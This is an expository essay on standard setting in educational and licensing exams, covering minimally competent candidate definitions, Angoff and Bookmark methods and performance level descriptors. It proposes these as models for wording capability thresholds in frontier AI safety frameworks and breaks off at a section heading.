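# The minimally competent candidate and performance level descriptors as models for defining a threshold AI

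## Standards, cut scores and capability thresholds

Standard setting is the branch of educational testing concerned with pass marks. An examining body, such as a medical college or a state education department, has to decide how good a performance must be to pass and which test score corresponds to that level. It usually describes the required level in words before choosing the score. The description often centres on an imagined person, the minimally competent candidate, who only just deserves to pass.

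Companies that build the most advanced AI models now face a similar decision. Their published policies also describe in words how capable a model must be before it needs stronger safeguards, and the companies must then decide whether a particular model fits the description. Testing specialists have been publishing methods for their version of the problem since the 1950s, while AI developers have had only a few years to work on theirs.

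### The standard and the score

In *Practice-Based Standard Setting* (The Bar Examiner, 2002), Michael Kane, who directed research at the US National Conference of Bar Examiners, distinguishes performance standards from cut scores. In everyday use, "standard" can mean either. A performance standard describes the level of competence that the test's purpose requires. A cut score, which Kane calls a "passing score", is the point on the test's scale at or above which candidates pass. It puts the standard into operation, so a pass is meant to show that a candidate has reached the level of competence the standard describes.

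Most people would accept that a lifeguard must be able to swim out some distance and bring back an unconscious person. That requirement is a performance standard. People who agree on it can still disagree about how far and how fast the lifeguard must swim and how heavy the person should be, and they have no cut score until they settle those points.

The description of a standard can be vague and the cut score can be imprecise, and Kane considers vagueness in the description the more serious fault. An examining body that is confident of its standard can tolerate some uncertainty about the score, but without a clear standard it has no basis for choosing even a rough score. This is the main reason for writing the description first, and practical manuals make it a rule. In *A Primer on Setting Cut Scores on Tests of Educational Achievement*, for example, Zieky and Perie tell education officials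 to finish the descriptions before work on the cut scores begins.

There is also a more mundane reason. A cut score belongs to one test. If next year's paper is harder, 60 marks out of 100 means something different, while the description of what a passing candidate can do need not change. (Examining bodies can link two papers statistically, through questions that appear in both, but that only carries the old standard forward. It doesn't justify it.)

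The choice of number can still have large consequences. Kane opens with an example from June 1998, when the US National Institutes of Health lowered the body mass index at which an adult counts as overweight. For someone five feet six inches tall, the line moved from about 170 pounds to about 155, and the change reclassified 29 million Americans as overweight. Any defence of the new line rests on the institutes' evidence linking higher weights to illness.

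Early researchers often assumed that these methods made a pass mark objective. According to Cizek's teaching module *Setting Passing Scores* (1996), they treated the task as estimating a right answer that a good enough method would find. In 1978 Gene Glass argued that every such standard is arbitrary. Several of his colleagues agreed that standards rest on judgment, but replied that judgment need not be capricious. The Bar Examiner's *Standard Setting 101*, a later introduction for people who run bar exams, takes the same position. It says that people set standards rather than discover them, so a pass mark should be judged by whether it achieves its purpose without unacceptable drawbacks.

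Kane thinks Glass went too far, because some standards are much better justified than others. If a job regularly involves lifting 50-pound objects, a rule that new employees must be able to lift 50 pounds without undue risk hardly needs defending. High-school graduation tests are at the other extreme. Future engineers need trigonometry and perhaps calculus, many adults get by on arithmetic, and nothing outside the school determines how much mathematics a graduate has to know. Kane concludes that a standard is easiest to defend when it is based on a well-defined requirement in the real world and falling short of it poses some specific risk. American courts have reasoned similarly, striking down a number of minimum heights and weights for police and fire departments because nobody had demonstrated a connection with doing the job.

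### What happens at a standard-setting meeting

The details depend heavily on the method, but the order of the steps is fairly consistent across the manuals, including the Academy of Medical Royal Colleges' *Guidance for standard setting* (2015), which covers specialist medical exams in the UK.

1. The body responsible for the exam states its purpose: which decisions the cut score will serve, and why it needs a cut score at all.
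2. It recruits and trains a panel of people who know both the subject and the candidates, commonly 10 to 15 of them.
3. The panelists discuss and write down what the borderline candidate, the one who only just meets the standard, knows and can do.
4. Each panelist goes through the test and judges how that candidate would perform on it.
5. The panelists discuss their judgments, often with data on how real candidates scored, and may then revise them in another round.
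6. The panel's figure goes as a recommendation to the authority in charge of the exam, which can accept, adjust or reject it.

For licensing exams, the most common procedure for the fourth step is the Angoff method, named after William Angoff. Each panelist reads each question and estimates the probability that a borderline candidate would answer it correctly. The organisers average the estimates for each question and add up the averages to get the cut score. Kane gives the simplified example of a four-question test with averages of 0.5, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.8. These sum to 2, so a candidate needs two correct answers to pass.

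Kane points out that the hypothetical candidate experts are asked to imagine is an abstraction, and that a multiple-choice question is not a sample of professional work. For licensing exams, he prefers methods in which panelists look at what real candidates did. They might, for instance, pick out the candidates who seem to be exactly on the line between passing and failing, and use that group's median score as the cut score. But panelists still need some idea of where the line is before they can say who is on it, and Cizek thinks all standard setting depends on a hypothetical person or on some abstraction such as "borderline proficiency".

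Describing performance levels and setting cut scores properly takes a lot of time. Zieky and Perie estimate the work for a modest programme that tests reading and mathematics in six school grades, with three levels of performance. It needs 36 descriptions, and 12 panels to set the cut scores. With 13 judges on each panel for two days, this takes 312 days of judges' time, plus 96 days for the staff who run the meetings.

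The sixth step is needed because a cut score always produces mistakes, and somebody has to decide which are worse. Test scores contain random error, so some candidates who deserve to fail will pass and some who deserve to pass will fail. Examiners cannot tell which candidates were misclassified, only that most of them are near the cut score. The chapter on licensing in *Educational Measurement* (2026), a reference work for testing specialists, notes that nobody can check whether people who failed a professional licensing exam would have practised badly, because they cannot practise without a licence.

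An authority can choose which error it would rather make. The Academy of Medical Royal Colleges asks for an explicit policy on the relative consequences of failing a competent candidate and passing an incompetent one. An authority more worried about passing an incompetent surgeon can set the cut score above the panel's figure without changing the description. Anyone comparing the cut score with the panel's figure can then see how much caution the authority added.

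That kind of visibility depends on keeping records, which the manuals strongly recommend. Zieky and Perie advise organisers to assume that someone will have to reconstruct and defend every part of the study long after the participants have forgotten the details. The Academy wants the standard and an account of how the examiners arrived at it to be open to candidates and others with a legitimate interest.

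### Frontier safety frameworks

A frontier safety framework is a published policy in which a developer of the most advanced general-purpose ("frontier") models sets out which capabilities call for which safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum's *Components of Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* recounts that governments and companies officially recognised such policies in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. The Forum is an industry body whose members are frontier developers, so its descriptions of what works may not be impartial.

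Every framework contains thresholds, which are points set in advance at which the developer should do more. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) describes several forms they could take. A threshold can be an amount of computation used in training, which is easy to measure but a poor guide to danger, since smaller models can have harmful abilities and larger ones can be benign. It can be a level of risk, as in aviation, where regulators set an acceptable probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour. That would be the most direct approach, but nobody has the historical data to estimate such probabilities for AI. Most developers use something in between, the capability threshold, which specifies something the model can do. The Forum's example is a system able to give clear instructions for synthesising a highly lethal and transmissible pathogen.

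When a model reaches a capability threshold, the developer must respond, which may mean examining the model more closely, protecting it better or restricting its release. The finding also informs decisions about further development. The Forum gives two reasons for setting the threshold beforehand. Some safeguards take a long time to build, and a company that waits until the model exists is likely to weigh the model's risks against its benefits in an ad hoc way.

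These thresholds do fairly well by Kane's criterion. Each exists because of a particular harm, which makes them closer to the lifeguard example than to the graduation test. The difficulty is deciding whether a model has crossed one. A capability threshold is a sentence or a short paragraph, while the evidence about a model consists of scores on automated tests, the opinions of specialists who have spent time probing it, and trials in which some people attempt a task with the model and others without it. Such trials measure uplift, or how much better people do with the model's help. The result depends on the baseline, meaning what the comparison group has to work with, such as an ordinary search engine or last year's AI models. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) describes the choice of baseline as an open question. The Forum's brief on thresholds says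 the same of the more basic question of how a developer should determine that a model has crossed a threshold.

OpenAI had to make such a determination in the late summer of 2026. Its Preparedness Framework has a threshold for cybersecurity named Critical. On August 18, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, the company reported preliminary evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might meet it. Two weeks later, after further evaluations, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra did meet the threshold, the first of the company's models to do so, and therefore required stronger safeguards. Part of the evidence came from expert-led testing. InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that in this testing the model found previously unknown vulnerabilities in a browser and an operating system kernel,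 and built working exploits for them. Constantin (2026) had already reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that the company was rewriting the framework.

OpenAI's threshold can be compared with an exam standard. The National Assessment of Educational Progress, which tests samples of American schoolchildren, defines its "proficient" level as "solid academic performance and demonstrated competence over challenging subject matter". In its plain-language account, OpenAI describes a Critical model as one that, with the right tools and access, can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them "across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step".

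Both are performance standards in Kane's sense, and both use words of degree, such as "solid" and "many", without giving a number. The American assessment follows its general definition with separate descriptions for each subject and grade. A proficient fourth-grade reader, for example, should be able to extend the ideas in a text by drawing inferences and conclusions and by connecting it to their own experience. Panels then tie the descriptions to scores. AI developers more often judge a model directly from the general wording.

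For a model far above the threshold, this may not matter much. Astra's exploits against a browser and a kernel are strong evidence that it meets the threshold on almost any reading. But suppose a weaker model had exploited the browser and not the kernel, or had exploited both with hints from an expert at two or three points. Two careful evaluators could read the same sentence and the same test results and reach opposite conclusions, and an outsider would have no good way to tell who had applied the threshold correctly. Exam panels face this problem with every borderline candidate, which is why they describe that candidate before they look at the scores.

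Developers could likewise describe the minimally dangerous model, one that only just meets the capability threshold. No one seems to have published such a description, so it is unclear whether one would make the thresholds easier for developers to apply and for others to check. If Kane is right, more and better testing will not answer that question by itself, because a test result can only be as clear as the standard it is supposed to meet.

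## Describing the minimally competent candidate

### Where the idea came from

Examiners have set pass marks by imagining a student who barely passes since at least 1954, when Leo Nedelsky published a method for multiple-choice tests. *A Study of the Reliability of Nedelsky's Method* (Kastrinos and Livingston, 1982) describes how judges go through each question and cross out the answers that "the lowest D- student should be able to reject as incorrect". The method assumes that this student, who has only just avoided an F, guesses among the remaining answers. If the student should be able to rule out three of five answers, the chance of getting the question right is one half. The cut score is the sum of these chances over the whole test.

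William Angoff's *Scales, Norms, and Equivalent Scores*, a 1971 chapter that the Educational Testing Service reissued as a book in 1984, dropped the crossing-out. The judge thinks of a "minimally acceptable person" and decides whether that person would answer each question correctly. A footnote offered a variation in which judges give a probability instead of a yes or no, and this variation became the Angoff method. Livingston and Zieky's *Passing Scores* (1982), a practical manual for whoever has to choose the pass mark, called the same person the borderline test-taker. Zieky and Perie's primer still reprints much of the manual's account of the methods.

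In Nedelsky's method, judges decide what the student *should* be able to do, while in Angoff's they predict what the person *would* do. Medical educators were arguing about that difference decades later.

### A point on the scale

The description of "borderline candidates" is supposed to pick out a single level of ability, though the term is easy to read as a category of people, like "average students". *The Angoff Method of Standard Setting* (2014), a guide from the testing firm Assessment Strategies Inc., places the candidate right on the line between acceptable and unacceptable performance, so anyone weaker should fail. If panelists instead pictured everyone who passes without distinction, their estimates would fit somebody in the middle of that group, and the cut score would fail the weaker half, who deserve to pass.

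One common instruction makes this mistake more likely. Panelists who struggle to give a probability are told to imagine 100 borderline students and say how many would answer correctly, as *Determining intra-standard-setter inconsistency in the Angoff method* describes. The 100 students are only a way of expressing a probability. They all have the same ability, so if 70 would answer correctly, each has a 0.7 chance of doing so.

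In the statistics behind many exams, the candidate is literally a point. The Rasch model puts a candidate's ability (θ) and a question's difficulty (β) on one scale, and gives the probability of a correct answer as 1/(1 + e^−(θ − β)). When ability equals difficulty, the chance is one half. For a chance of 0.67, ability has to exceed difficulty by 0.708, which is the natural logarithm of 0.67/0.33. By the end of a standard-setting meeting that uses this model, the minimally competent candidate is one value of θ. (Descriptions of a whole level of performance, from its bottom to its top, are a different kind of document with their own drafting rules.)

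### Drafting the description

Drafters begin with what passing the exam allows someone to do. The Academy of Medical Royal Colleges suggests labels that reflect the exam's purpose, such as "day one consultant", and wants panelists to know that reference group well. The label determines much of what the candidate must be able to do. A doctor who will work under supervision needs to know when to call for help, while one who will work alone must also be able to cope without it.

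The description's content comes from a study of the job, usually a survey in which practitioners report which tasks they perform, how often, and how serious a mistake would be. This keeps the drafters from relying on what they happened to learn in their own training.

The drafters then work through the content area by area. *Overview and current management of computerized adaptive testing in licensing/certification examinations* outlines a procedure in which a panel reviews a general definition of minimal competence and then lists, for each area, the knowledge, skills and abilities of a candidate who only just meets it. A useful list covers what this candidate does reliably, what they do with errors, and what they cannot yet do. Drafters can easily leave out the last two because people naturally describe competence by its achievements, but the errors and gaps distinguish this candidate from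 one who passes comfortably.

It helps to set the candidate beside a weaker and a stronger one. Hambleton and De Champlain (2013), in *Recommending a Passing Score on the National Assessment Collaboration (NAC) Examination*, report how Canadian examiners did this for a test of doctors trained abroad, in which candidates see simulated patients at a series of stations. The examiners described three levels for each of nine competencies. Abridged, three of the rows look like this:

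| Skill | Unacceptable | Just qualified | Acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking a history | Misses key points; questions seem irrelevant | Gets some but not most of the essential facts, enough for adequate care | Gets most or all of the essential facts, in a logical order |
| Physical examination | Poor technique; may cause unnecessary discomfort | Inconsistent technique; does no harm but may not notice discomfort | Consistently good technique; explains each action |
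| Choosing investigations | Inappropriate; may endanger the patient | Mainly appropriate, with some unnecessary tests | Appropriate; weighs risks and benefits |

The middle column would be hard to apply on its own. "Some but not most" of the essential facts is much clearer next to "most or all", and the left-hand column sets a limit by describing harm that the just qualified candidate does not cause.

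A panel can write its own description of the candidate, or the examining body can supply one for the panel to discuss. The second option lets the authority responsible for the exam decide how demanding it should be. In either case, the panelists need the description in front of them while they judge, because judging takes hours and their idea of the candidate can easily change along the way.

### The Canadian medical exam of 2025

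The Medical Council of Canada's *Technical report on the 2025 standard-setting exercise for the MCCQE Part I* (2025) documents one of these exercises from beginning to end. The exam tests medical knowledge and clinical decision-making at the end of medical school, and candidates who pass typically go on to supervised practice. The council had shortened the exam and removed a component, so it needed a new cut score. More than 580 physicians volunteered for the panel. The council chose 24, and 23 of them came to Ottawa in July 2025. It divided the panel into two matched subpanels to see whether separate groups would reach similar results.

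The council's medical education advisor and two members of its Exam Oversight Committee had already written a definition of the minimally competent candidate, which the committee had approved. In their four-sentence definition, the candidate can be trusted to provide safe care in Canada and has enough knowledge and reasoning ability to manage common problems "reasonably" after assessing them, and to identify situations that threaten a patient's life. This person also recognises the limits of their own ability, knows how to get urgent help, and is ready for the next stage of training, which begins under supervision.

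In the second and most informative sentence, the candidate has to *manage* common problems but only *identify* life-threatening ones. A panelist judging an emergency-medicine question can combine this with the sentence about getting help and infer that the minimum includes recognising the emergency but may not include treating it alone.

Other parts of the definition are weaker. It uses "minimum", "sufficient" and "reasonably" without specifying the degree each implies. It begins by describing the candidate as someone who "attains the minimum passing score", but the panel had met in Ottawa to determine that score. It also mentions no shortcomings beyond the need for help and supervision. The version that the Medical Council of Canada (2018) used for the previous exercise was shorter and vaguer about content, but it stated that the candidate's performance is acceptable despite gaps in knowledge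 and clinical decision-making.

On the first afternoon the panelists spent about 45 minutes on the definition of the minimally competent candidate. They pictured one, discussed what that candidate can do and finds difficult, and considered what separates that candidate from an incompetent one. The next day each panelist worked alone for up to three hours, with a printed copy of the definition, on 210 questions arranged from easiest to hardest. Using the Bookmark method, they placed a marker where the minimally competent candidate's chance of a correct answer falls below 0.67. The council took the median for each subpanel and averaged the two.

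| | Lowest and highest bookmark (θ) | Subpanel cut scores (θ) | Panel cut score (θ) | Canadian graduates failing at first attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | −0.33 and 1.72 | 0.70 and 0.47 | 0.58 | 3.7% |
| Round 2 | 0.39 and 1.15 | 0.71 and 0.77 | 0.74 | 8.3% |

The panelists' first-round bookmarks were very far apart. On a question that the most lenient panelist's candidate had a 50% chance of answering correctly, the strictest panelist's candidate would have had a chance of about 89%. The panelists had all discussed the same definition and had it in front of them. In the survey at the end of the meeting, all 22 who answered the question recalled being clear or very clear about the definition when they began judging that day, so panelists can evidently feel clear about a definition and still picture different candidates.

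Between the rounds the panelists saw the provisional cut score and how many people would fail, compared this with failure rates from earlier years, and discussed it. The second-round judgments were much closer together, and higher. The definition had not changed, so the convergence must owe something to the discussion, the practice or the failure rates. Fifteen of the 22 said that the description had influenced where they put their bookmark, while 16 named their own sense of how difficult the questions were and 11 named the failure data. (Controlled experiments are a better guide to what descriptions do to panelists' agreement than one meeting can be.)

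The Exam Oversight Committee unanimously approved 0.74. Moving from the first-round figure to the final one raised the number of failures from about 101 to about 227 among the 2,734 Canadian graduates who took the exam for the first time that April.

### Building a Better Bar

The Canadian definition rested on the judgment of three people and the approval of a committee. In *Building a Better Bar*, Merritt and Cornett (2020) sought a definition for American lawyers with more evidence behind it. They argued that the bar exam had existed for over a century without an agreed, evidence-based definition of minimum competence, so nobody could know whether it measured competence or simply kept people out.

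The National Conference of Bar Examiners had recently collected 14,846 survey responses about the work of new lawyers, and California's state bar had collected 16,190. But the surveys covered broad areas such as "contracts" and did not identify what a new lawyer needs to know about them. They also did not separate what lawyers knew on their first day from what they learned during their first years, and only the former can count as the minimum for a licensing exam.

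Merritt and Cornett's team ran 50 focus groups in 18 locations across 12 states between August 2019 and May 2020. They heard from 201 lawyers, one of them in an individual interview. Of these, 159 had held a licence for only a few years and 42 supervised new lawyers. Facilitators asked which legal principles and skills people had used in their first year, whether these were already familiar, how they learned the rest, what mistakes they made and what would have prevented them. Coding the more than 75 hours of transcribed discussion took seven months.

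For anyone drafting a description, the most useful part of the method is how the researchers decided what belonged in the minimum. If a lawyer's mistake had harmed a client, they took it as a sign that the lawyer should have had the missing ability before starting to practise. If one ability made others easy to acquire, they considered it more likely to belong in the minimum than those others.

Merritt and Cornett listed the ability to act in accordance with the rules of professional conduct, rather than knowledge of the rules, because new lawyers who had studied them still made mistakes. One had revealed a client's bottom line to a mediator without the client's authority. This ability is one of 12 "building blocks", which also include interpreting legal materials, interacting effectively with clients and managing a workload responsibly. The bar exam tests memorised law heavily, but participants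 thought that relying on memorised law was dangerous, and one said it would get a lawyer sued.

The study also found that a majority of the new lawyers had taken on substantial responsibility for clients with little or no supervision, some of them from their first day. Merritt and Cornett conclude that licensing should assume new lawyers will have no supervision. The Canadian definition includes supervision, so that part of it could not be used to describe a minimally competent American lawyer.

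As a source of content this seems to me clearly better than a few experts writing from memory.

Every participant had passed the bar, so the study included nobody just below the passing line, and it recorded only the mistakes that lawyers noticed and were willing to mention. The building blocks also describe abilities with words like "effectively" and "responsibly", so a panel still has to decide how well a new lawyer must do each thing.

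### How drafts go wrong

A description of the minimally competent candidate can drift upwards until it fits an average or even an ideal candidate. Specialists are prone to this because they expect everyone to know the basics of their field. Employers can also overstate the minimum. The supervisors in Merritt and Cornett's groups valued long hours and deference, which may make someone a welcome colleague but aren't part of the minimum a client needs. A description has drifted if it gives the candidate no weaknesses, or if it would fit equally well in the "acceptable" column of a table like the Canadian one.

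A mistake in the description of the minimally competent candidate can show up in the exam results. At the Medical Council of Canada's 2018 meeting, some panelists saw the failure rates and decided they had expected too little of the candidate, while others decided they had been too harsh. A surprising failure rate is a good reason to reread the description, but it doesn't prove it wrong, since the candidates may really have been weak. The Academy of Medical Royal Colleges accepts that a properly run process may occasionally pass nobody.

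Another error is to describe the candidate's character when the exam can only show performance. In Hambleton and De Champlain's report, the general description of an unacceptable candidate includes someone who "seems uncertain and lacks confidence", and the acceptable one is "caring". Abed and Elaraby (2022), in *Measuring the Effect of Using a Borderline Students’ Characteristics Model on Reliability*, tested a description of borderline medical students with four headings, one of which was "general personal characteristics". Manner matters in medicine, and examiners can fairly assess whether a doctor explains things clearly or respects a patient's modesty. But a candidate can be nervous and still collect every essential fact, or confident and miss half of them. A drafter can catch this error by asking what on the score sheet would show that a phrase was true. If nothing would, the phrase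 will mostly reflect the examiner's impression of the person.

The word "borderline" can mean "just passing" or "too close to call". *An inexpensive retrospective standard setting method based on item facilities* specifies that it means a borderline pass. In *Comparison of Standard Setting Procedures to Establish Defensible Passing Standards*, it covers both marginal passes and marginal fails. The Academy's glossary uses both meanings. In its entry on the Angoff method, the borderline candidate is the imagined examinee, while its entry on borderline candidates concerns real people whose scores are so near the pass mark that the result may be wrong.

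The meaning of "borderline" affects who passes when examiners use the median score of real borderline candidates as the cut score. Hambleton and De Champlain give an example with scores of 3.5, 3.6, 3.7 and 4.0, whose median is 3.65, so two of the four candidates would fail. That is reasonable if "borderline" means undecided. But the label on that exam was "just qualified/borderline", and if all four performances were just good enough, two candidates who should pass would fail. Asking panelists whether the person they have described should pass is enough to expose the ambiguity. If they hesitate or disagree, they have been using the word in different senses.

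### Is the concept sound?

The medical educators Burr, Zahra and colleagues (2017) think better drafting will not be enough, and argue in *Angoff anchor statements* that the Angoff method rests on a confused question. They found published studies that described the candidate as minimally "acceptable", "competent", "proficient" or "qualified", and a British group that asked about "just safe" first-year doctors, as though these all meant the same thing. They also think the idea is circular. Their own institution had defined the minimally competent graduate as one who only just meets the standard, but the purpose of imagining this graduate was to find the standard.

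A description that defines the candidate only by the cut score is circular, as is the opening of the Canadian text. Naming things the candidate can do, such as recognising a life-threatening condition, removes the circularity because a panelist can check those abilities against a question without knowing the cut score. The variation in wording is a reason to choose one term and define it.

Their more serious objection is to asking panelists what a weak candidate *would* answer instead of what every candidate *should* know. To predict a weak candidate's answers, a panelist will probably think of weak students they have taught. If a subject has been taught poorly for years, the prediction will be low and so will the standard, however important the subject is to patients. Burr and colleagues suggest rating each question from 0 to 2 on how much other learning depends on the knowledge it tests,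 how often that knowledge comes up in practice, and how serious the consequences of getting it wrong are. With equal weights, a question rated 2, 1 and 2 would score five out of six, or 83%, and the cut score would be the average over all questions.

Rating questions only by importance would tie the standard more closely to patients' needs, but a harder exam would then fail more people of the same ability. Two questions can test equally important knowledge and still differ in difficulty because the wrong answers in one are more tempting. Burr and colleagues reply that judges can consider how important it is to rule out each tempting answer, and that question-writers can follow a common style. That may help, though judges would then partly be rating difficulty again. The Bookmark method instead uses real candidates' results to order the questions by difficulty before the judges see them.

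Judges who rate importance still need a description of the minimum, because they cannot say how much every new doctor must know about a topic without some idea of what new doctors have to do. A later paper by the same group, *Standard setting anchor statements*, compares the two approaches in a trial and acknowledges that judges using the modified Angoff method agree with one another fairly well.

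Other medical educators would keep the borderline candidate but require examiners to specify what the phrase means, who the candidate is, who is judging and what kind of assessment is involved. Another worry is that a candidate may be borderline at some tasks but not others. Homer, Pell and Fuller (2017) investigated this among final-year medical students in *Problematizing the concept of the ‘borderline’ group in performance assessments*. The concept remains in use despite these concerns. *AI-Assisted Angoff Standard Setting for Multiple-Choice Examinations in Medical Education* (2026) still describes the Angoff method, which is based on expert judgments of the minimally competent candidate, as widely used.

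## Writing performance level descriptors

A pass/fail exam needs a description of only one point, the line between passing and failing. School tests in the United States usually sort students into three or more levels, and since the No Child Left Behind Act of 2001 federal law has required states to describe those levels. Question writers use these performance level descriptors to decide what to test, panelists use them to see where one level stops and the next begins, and parents use them to understand their child's result.

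### Four kinds of descriptor

States often used one text for all of these purposes, and usually wrote it just before the panel met, when the test questions already existed. In 2012 the testing specialists Egan, Schneider and Ferrara proposed a separate descriptor for each use. *Reporting Achievement Level Descriptors for the National Assessment of Educational Progress* (Michaels, Egan and colleagues, 2018) summarises the scheme, and *Designing and Developing Educational Assessments* (Huff, Nichols and Schneider, 2025), a handbook chapter, still uses it.

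| Kind | What it describes | Usual writers | When they write it | Main readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy definition | How demanding the level should be, in a sentence or two | Policymakers, sometimes with subject experts | First | Policymakers, and whoever writes the other three |
| Range descriptor | Performance across the whole level | Teachers and other subject experts | Before the test questions | Question-writers |
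| Threshold descriptor | Performance at the very bottom of the level | Subject experts, working from the range descriptors | Before the cut scores | Panelists |
| Reporting descriptor | What students placed at the level have shown | Subject experts, working from results | After the cut scores | Parents, teachers, the public |

Egan, Schneider and Ferrara called the third kind a "target" descriptor. Each boundary between levels has its own target descriptor, which serves the same purpose as a description of the borderline candidate.

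Smarter Balanced's *Initial Achievement Level Descriptors and College Content-Readiness Policy* (2019) contains the first three kinds for tests that a group of American states share. The fourth came later, in separate reporting descriptors from Smarter Balanced. Here, abridged, is how the set treats measuring and graphing for eight- and nine-year-olds at two adjacent levels out of four:

| | Level 2 | Level 3 |
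|---|---|---|
| Policy definition | Partial understanding of the mathematics needed for college and careers, and partial ability to apply it | Adequate understanding and ability to apply it |
| Range descriptor | Measures lengths with a ruler marked in half inches; plots the results in half units; answers one-step questions about graphs | Measures lengths with a ruler marked in quarter inches; plots the results in quarter units; draws scaled graphs and answers two-step questions about them |
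| Threshold descriptor | Measures lengths with a ruler marked in half inches | Measures lengths with a ruler marked in quarter inches and plots the results in quarter inches |
| Reporting descriptor | Has nearly met the standard and may need further development | Has met the standard and shows progress toward mastery |

The policy definitions differ by one adjective, and two teachers could disagree about whether a child's understanding is partial or adequate, but they could settle the question about the ruler by giving the child a ruler.

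The threshold descriptors are shorter because a student just entering a level does not need every skill in its range. A student entering Level 2 has to measure but doesn't yet have to plot. In arithmetic, Level 4 students should be able to add and subtract fluently within 1,000 using several strategies, but a student just entering Level 4 only has to add. The levels are also cumulative. A student at the bottom of Level 3 should have all the skills in the ranges of Levels 1 and 2, so the Level 3 threshold descriptor covers only part of what that student should be able to do.

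The reporting descriptors that parents see no longer mention the ruler. Michaels and colleagues observe that these descriptors discuss no knowledge or skills and are really policy descriptors, although this fourth kind was meant to report what students had demonstrated. They were written for all of mathematics across three grades, which leaves little room for such detail. A parent who reads that a child has "nearly met" the standard learns little more than the number of the level.

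### Perie's order of work

In *A Guide to Understanding and Developing Performance Level Descriptors* (2007), Marianne Perie recommends that different people make different decisions, in a fixed order. Policymakers go first, choosing the number of levels and naming them. They should choose as few levels as the test's purpose allows, typically no more than four. Each boundary needs enough questions near it to separate the students on either side, and a test has a limited number of questions. Adding levels also makes the differences between them harder to describe. Of the 52 programmes Perie counted in 2007 (the states, Puerto Rico and the District of Columbia), 29 used four levels.

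People read meaning into a level's name before anyone defines it. Perie repeats the advice of Michael Beck, another testing specialist, to avoid comparisons with other students ("average"), terms that contradict themselves ("reasonable mastery") and words that imply movement ("approaching the standard"). Words that imply movement don't help panelists find the bottom of a level, because a student anywhere in the level might be approaching the next one. Numbers avoid the problem, and Smarter Balanced uses them, but member states can substitute names. Smarter Balanced's *Reporting Scores* gives "novice, developing, proficient, and advanced" as an example. "Novice" is on Beck's list of names to avoid, and "developing" implies movement, as "approaching" does.

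The policymakers then write a policy definition for each level, one or two sentences that apply to every subject and grade and establish how good is good enough. The lowest level does not strictly need a definition, because it contains everyone who falls short of the level above.

These short definitions can differ greatly between states. Under the 2001 Act all students had to be proficient by 2014, but each state decided what "proficient" meant. Arizona defined it as "solid academic performance on challenging subject matter". Florida's equivalent level required only "partial success" with challenging content and allowed for inconsistent performance. Perie expects less demanding definitions to produce lower cut scores, so that more students are classed as proficient even if they know the same amount. She quotes Robert Linn's 2005 conclusion that "proficient" had become "a meaningless designation".

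Subject experts add the content only after this. Perie recommends a committee of five to eight people who know the curriculum and the students. They read the policy definitions, the content standards and the test specification, which lists what the test covers and in what proportions. One way to start is to list what a student at a middle level knows and can do, then add to the list for the level above and remove items for the level below. The committee can look at real questions as examples but should not describe them in the descriptors. If this year's paper has a question about money and next year's has one about telling the time instead, a descriptor that mentions money will be out of date.

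The last step is to agree on the descriptors. Perie wants the subject experts and policymakers to settle the substance by the end of the workshop, so that only the wording is left to edit. Smarter Balanced took longer, starting in October 2012, when teachers, administrators and college faculty from the member states drafted its descriptors. Staff reviewed the draft, the public commented through an online survey, and state officials reviewed it again. Among other things, reviewers asked for clearer distinctions between the levels and more consistent terms. The states approved the descriptors by vote on 20 March 2013.

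### Wording a statement

Huff and colleagues build each statement from a verb, some content and a context, or in plainer words an action, the material it is done on, and the conditions. New York's descriptors for third-grade multiplication and division show how these parts can separate four levels:

- **Level 1:** interprets products of whole numbers, with factors of 5 or less, given pictures or objects to handle
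- **Level 2:** interprets products of whole numbers
- **Level 3:** interprets products and quotients of whole numbers
- **Level 4:** interprets and represents products and quotients of whole numbers

Level 2 removes two conditions that apply at Level 1, the help and the limit on the numbers. Level 3 adds division, which is new material, and Level 4 adds a new action. A teacher who disagrees with a student's placement can say which part of the statement the student fails to meet.

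The action has to be something an examiner can observe, and drafters need to agree on what each verb means. Huff and colleagues compare "identify" with "name". A child who picks "rhombus" from a list has identified the shape, while naming it means producing the word unprompted. A multiple-choice test can only measure whether the child can identify it. Huff and colleagues would still write "name" in a range descriptor that teachers will use in class, and give panelists a glossary that defines it as "identify". This works for the panel, but someone has to change the verb before the results go out, or the report will describe a skill the test didn't measure.

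The most developed rules for wording descriptors come from language teaching. In 2001 the Council of Europe published the Common European Framework of Reference for Languages, which describes ability in a foreign language at six levels, from A1 for beginners to C2. Its guidelines warn against statements like "Can use a range of appropriate strategies", because readers easily accept them without noticing that each reader interprets them differently. A descriptor should also be short, because teachers who tried out the European descriptors tended to reject or split any longer than about 25 words. And it should make sense by itself, so that a teacher can answer yes or no about a particular learner without consulting the levels above and below.

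The guidelines also prefer positive wording, which seems to conflict with the advice to list a borderline candidate's errors and gaps. They prefer it because learners use the European levels as goals, and a weakness such as a narrow vocabulary is not a goal. The Council of Europe accepts that this argument is weaker where a scale is used only to screen candidates. It still keeps most of the information about a weakness by stating it as a condition. For example, the learner can follow clear speech on familiar matters, provided they can ask for repetition from time to time.

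The rule that drafters break most often concerns how levels should differ. According to the guidelines, a principle dating from the 1940s is that a higher level should not merely replace "some" with "many" or "moderate" with "good". Distinctions should be "real, not word-processed", even if this leaves gaps in the scale where nobody can find a concrete difference. Perie's examples include a Puerto Rican English test on which proficient students "usually" identify the main idea of a passage and advanced students "consistently" do so. Florida's fifth-grade reading descriptors, which Michaels and colleagues reprint, give almost identical lists of six skills for Levels 3 and 5, which Level 3 students can "generally" manage and Level 5 students can "consistently" manage. New Jersey, by contrast, expected its advanced readers to also combine details from a text to generate new ideas.

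Perie does not think either approach is always right. Two students may have the same skills and differ only in how reliably they use them, and a state may want every child to master the same things before anyone moves on. These are fair reasons to describe reliability, but they don't justify the word "usually", because a drafter can specify how often, such as finding the main idea in four passages out of five.

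### "Should" and "can"

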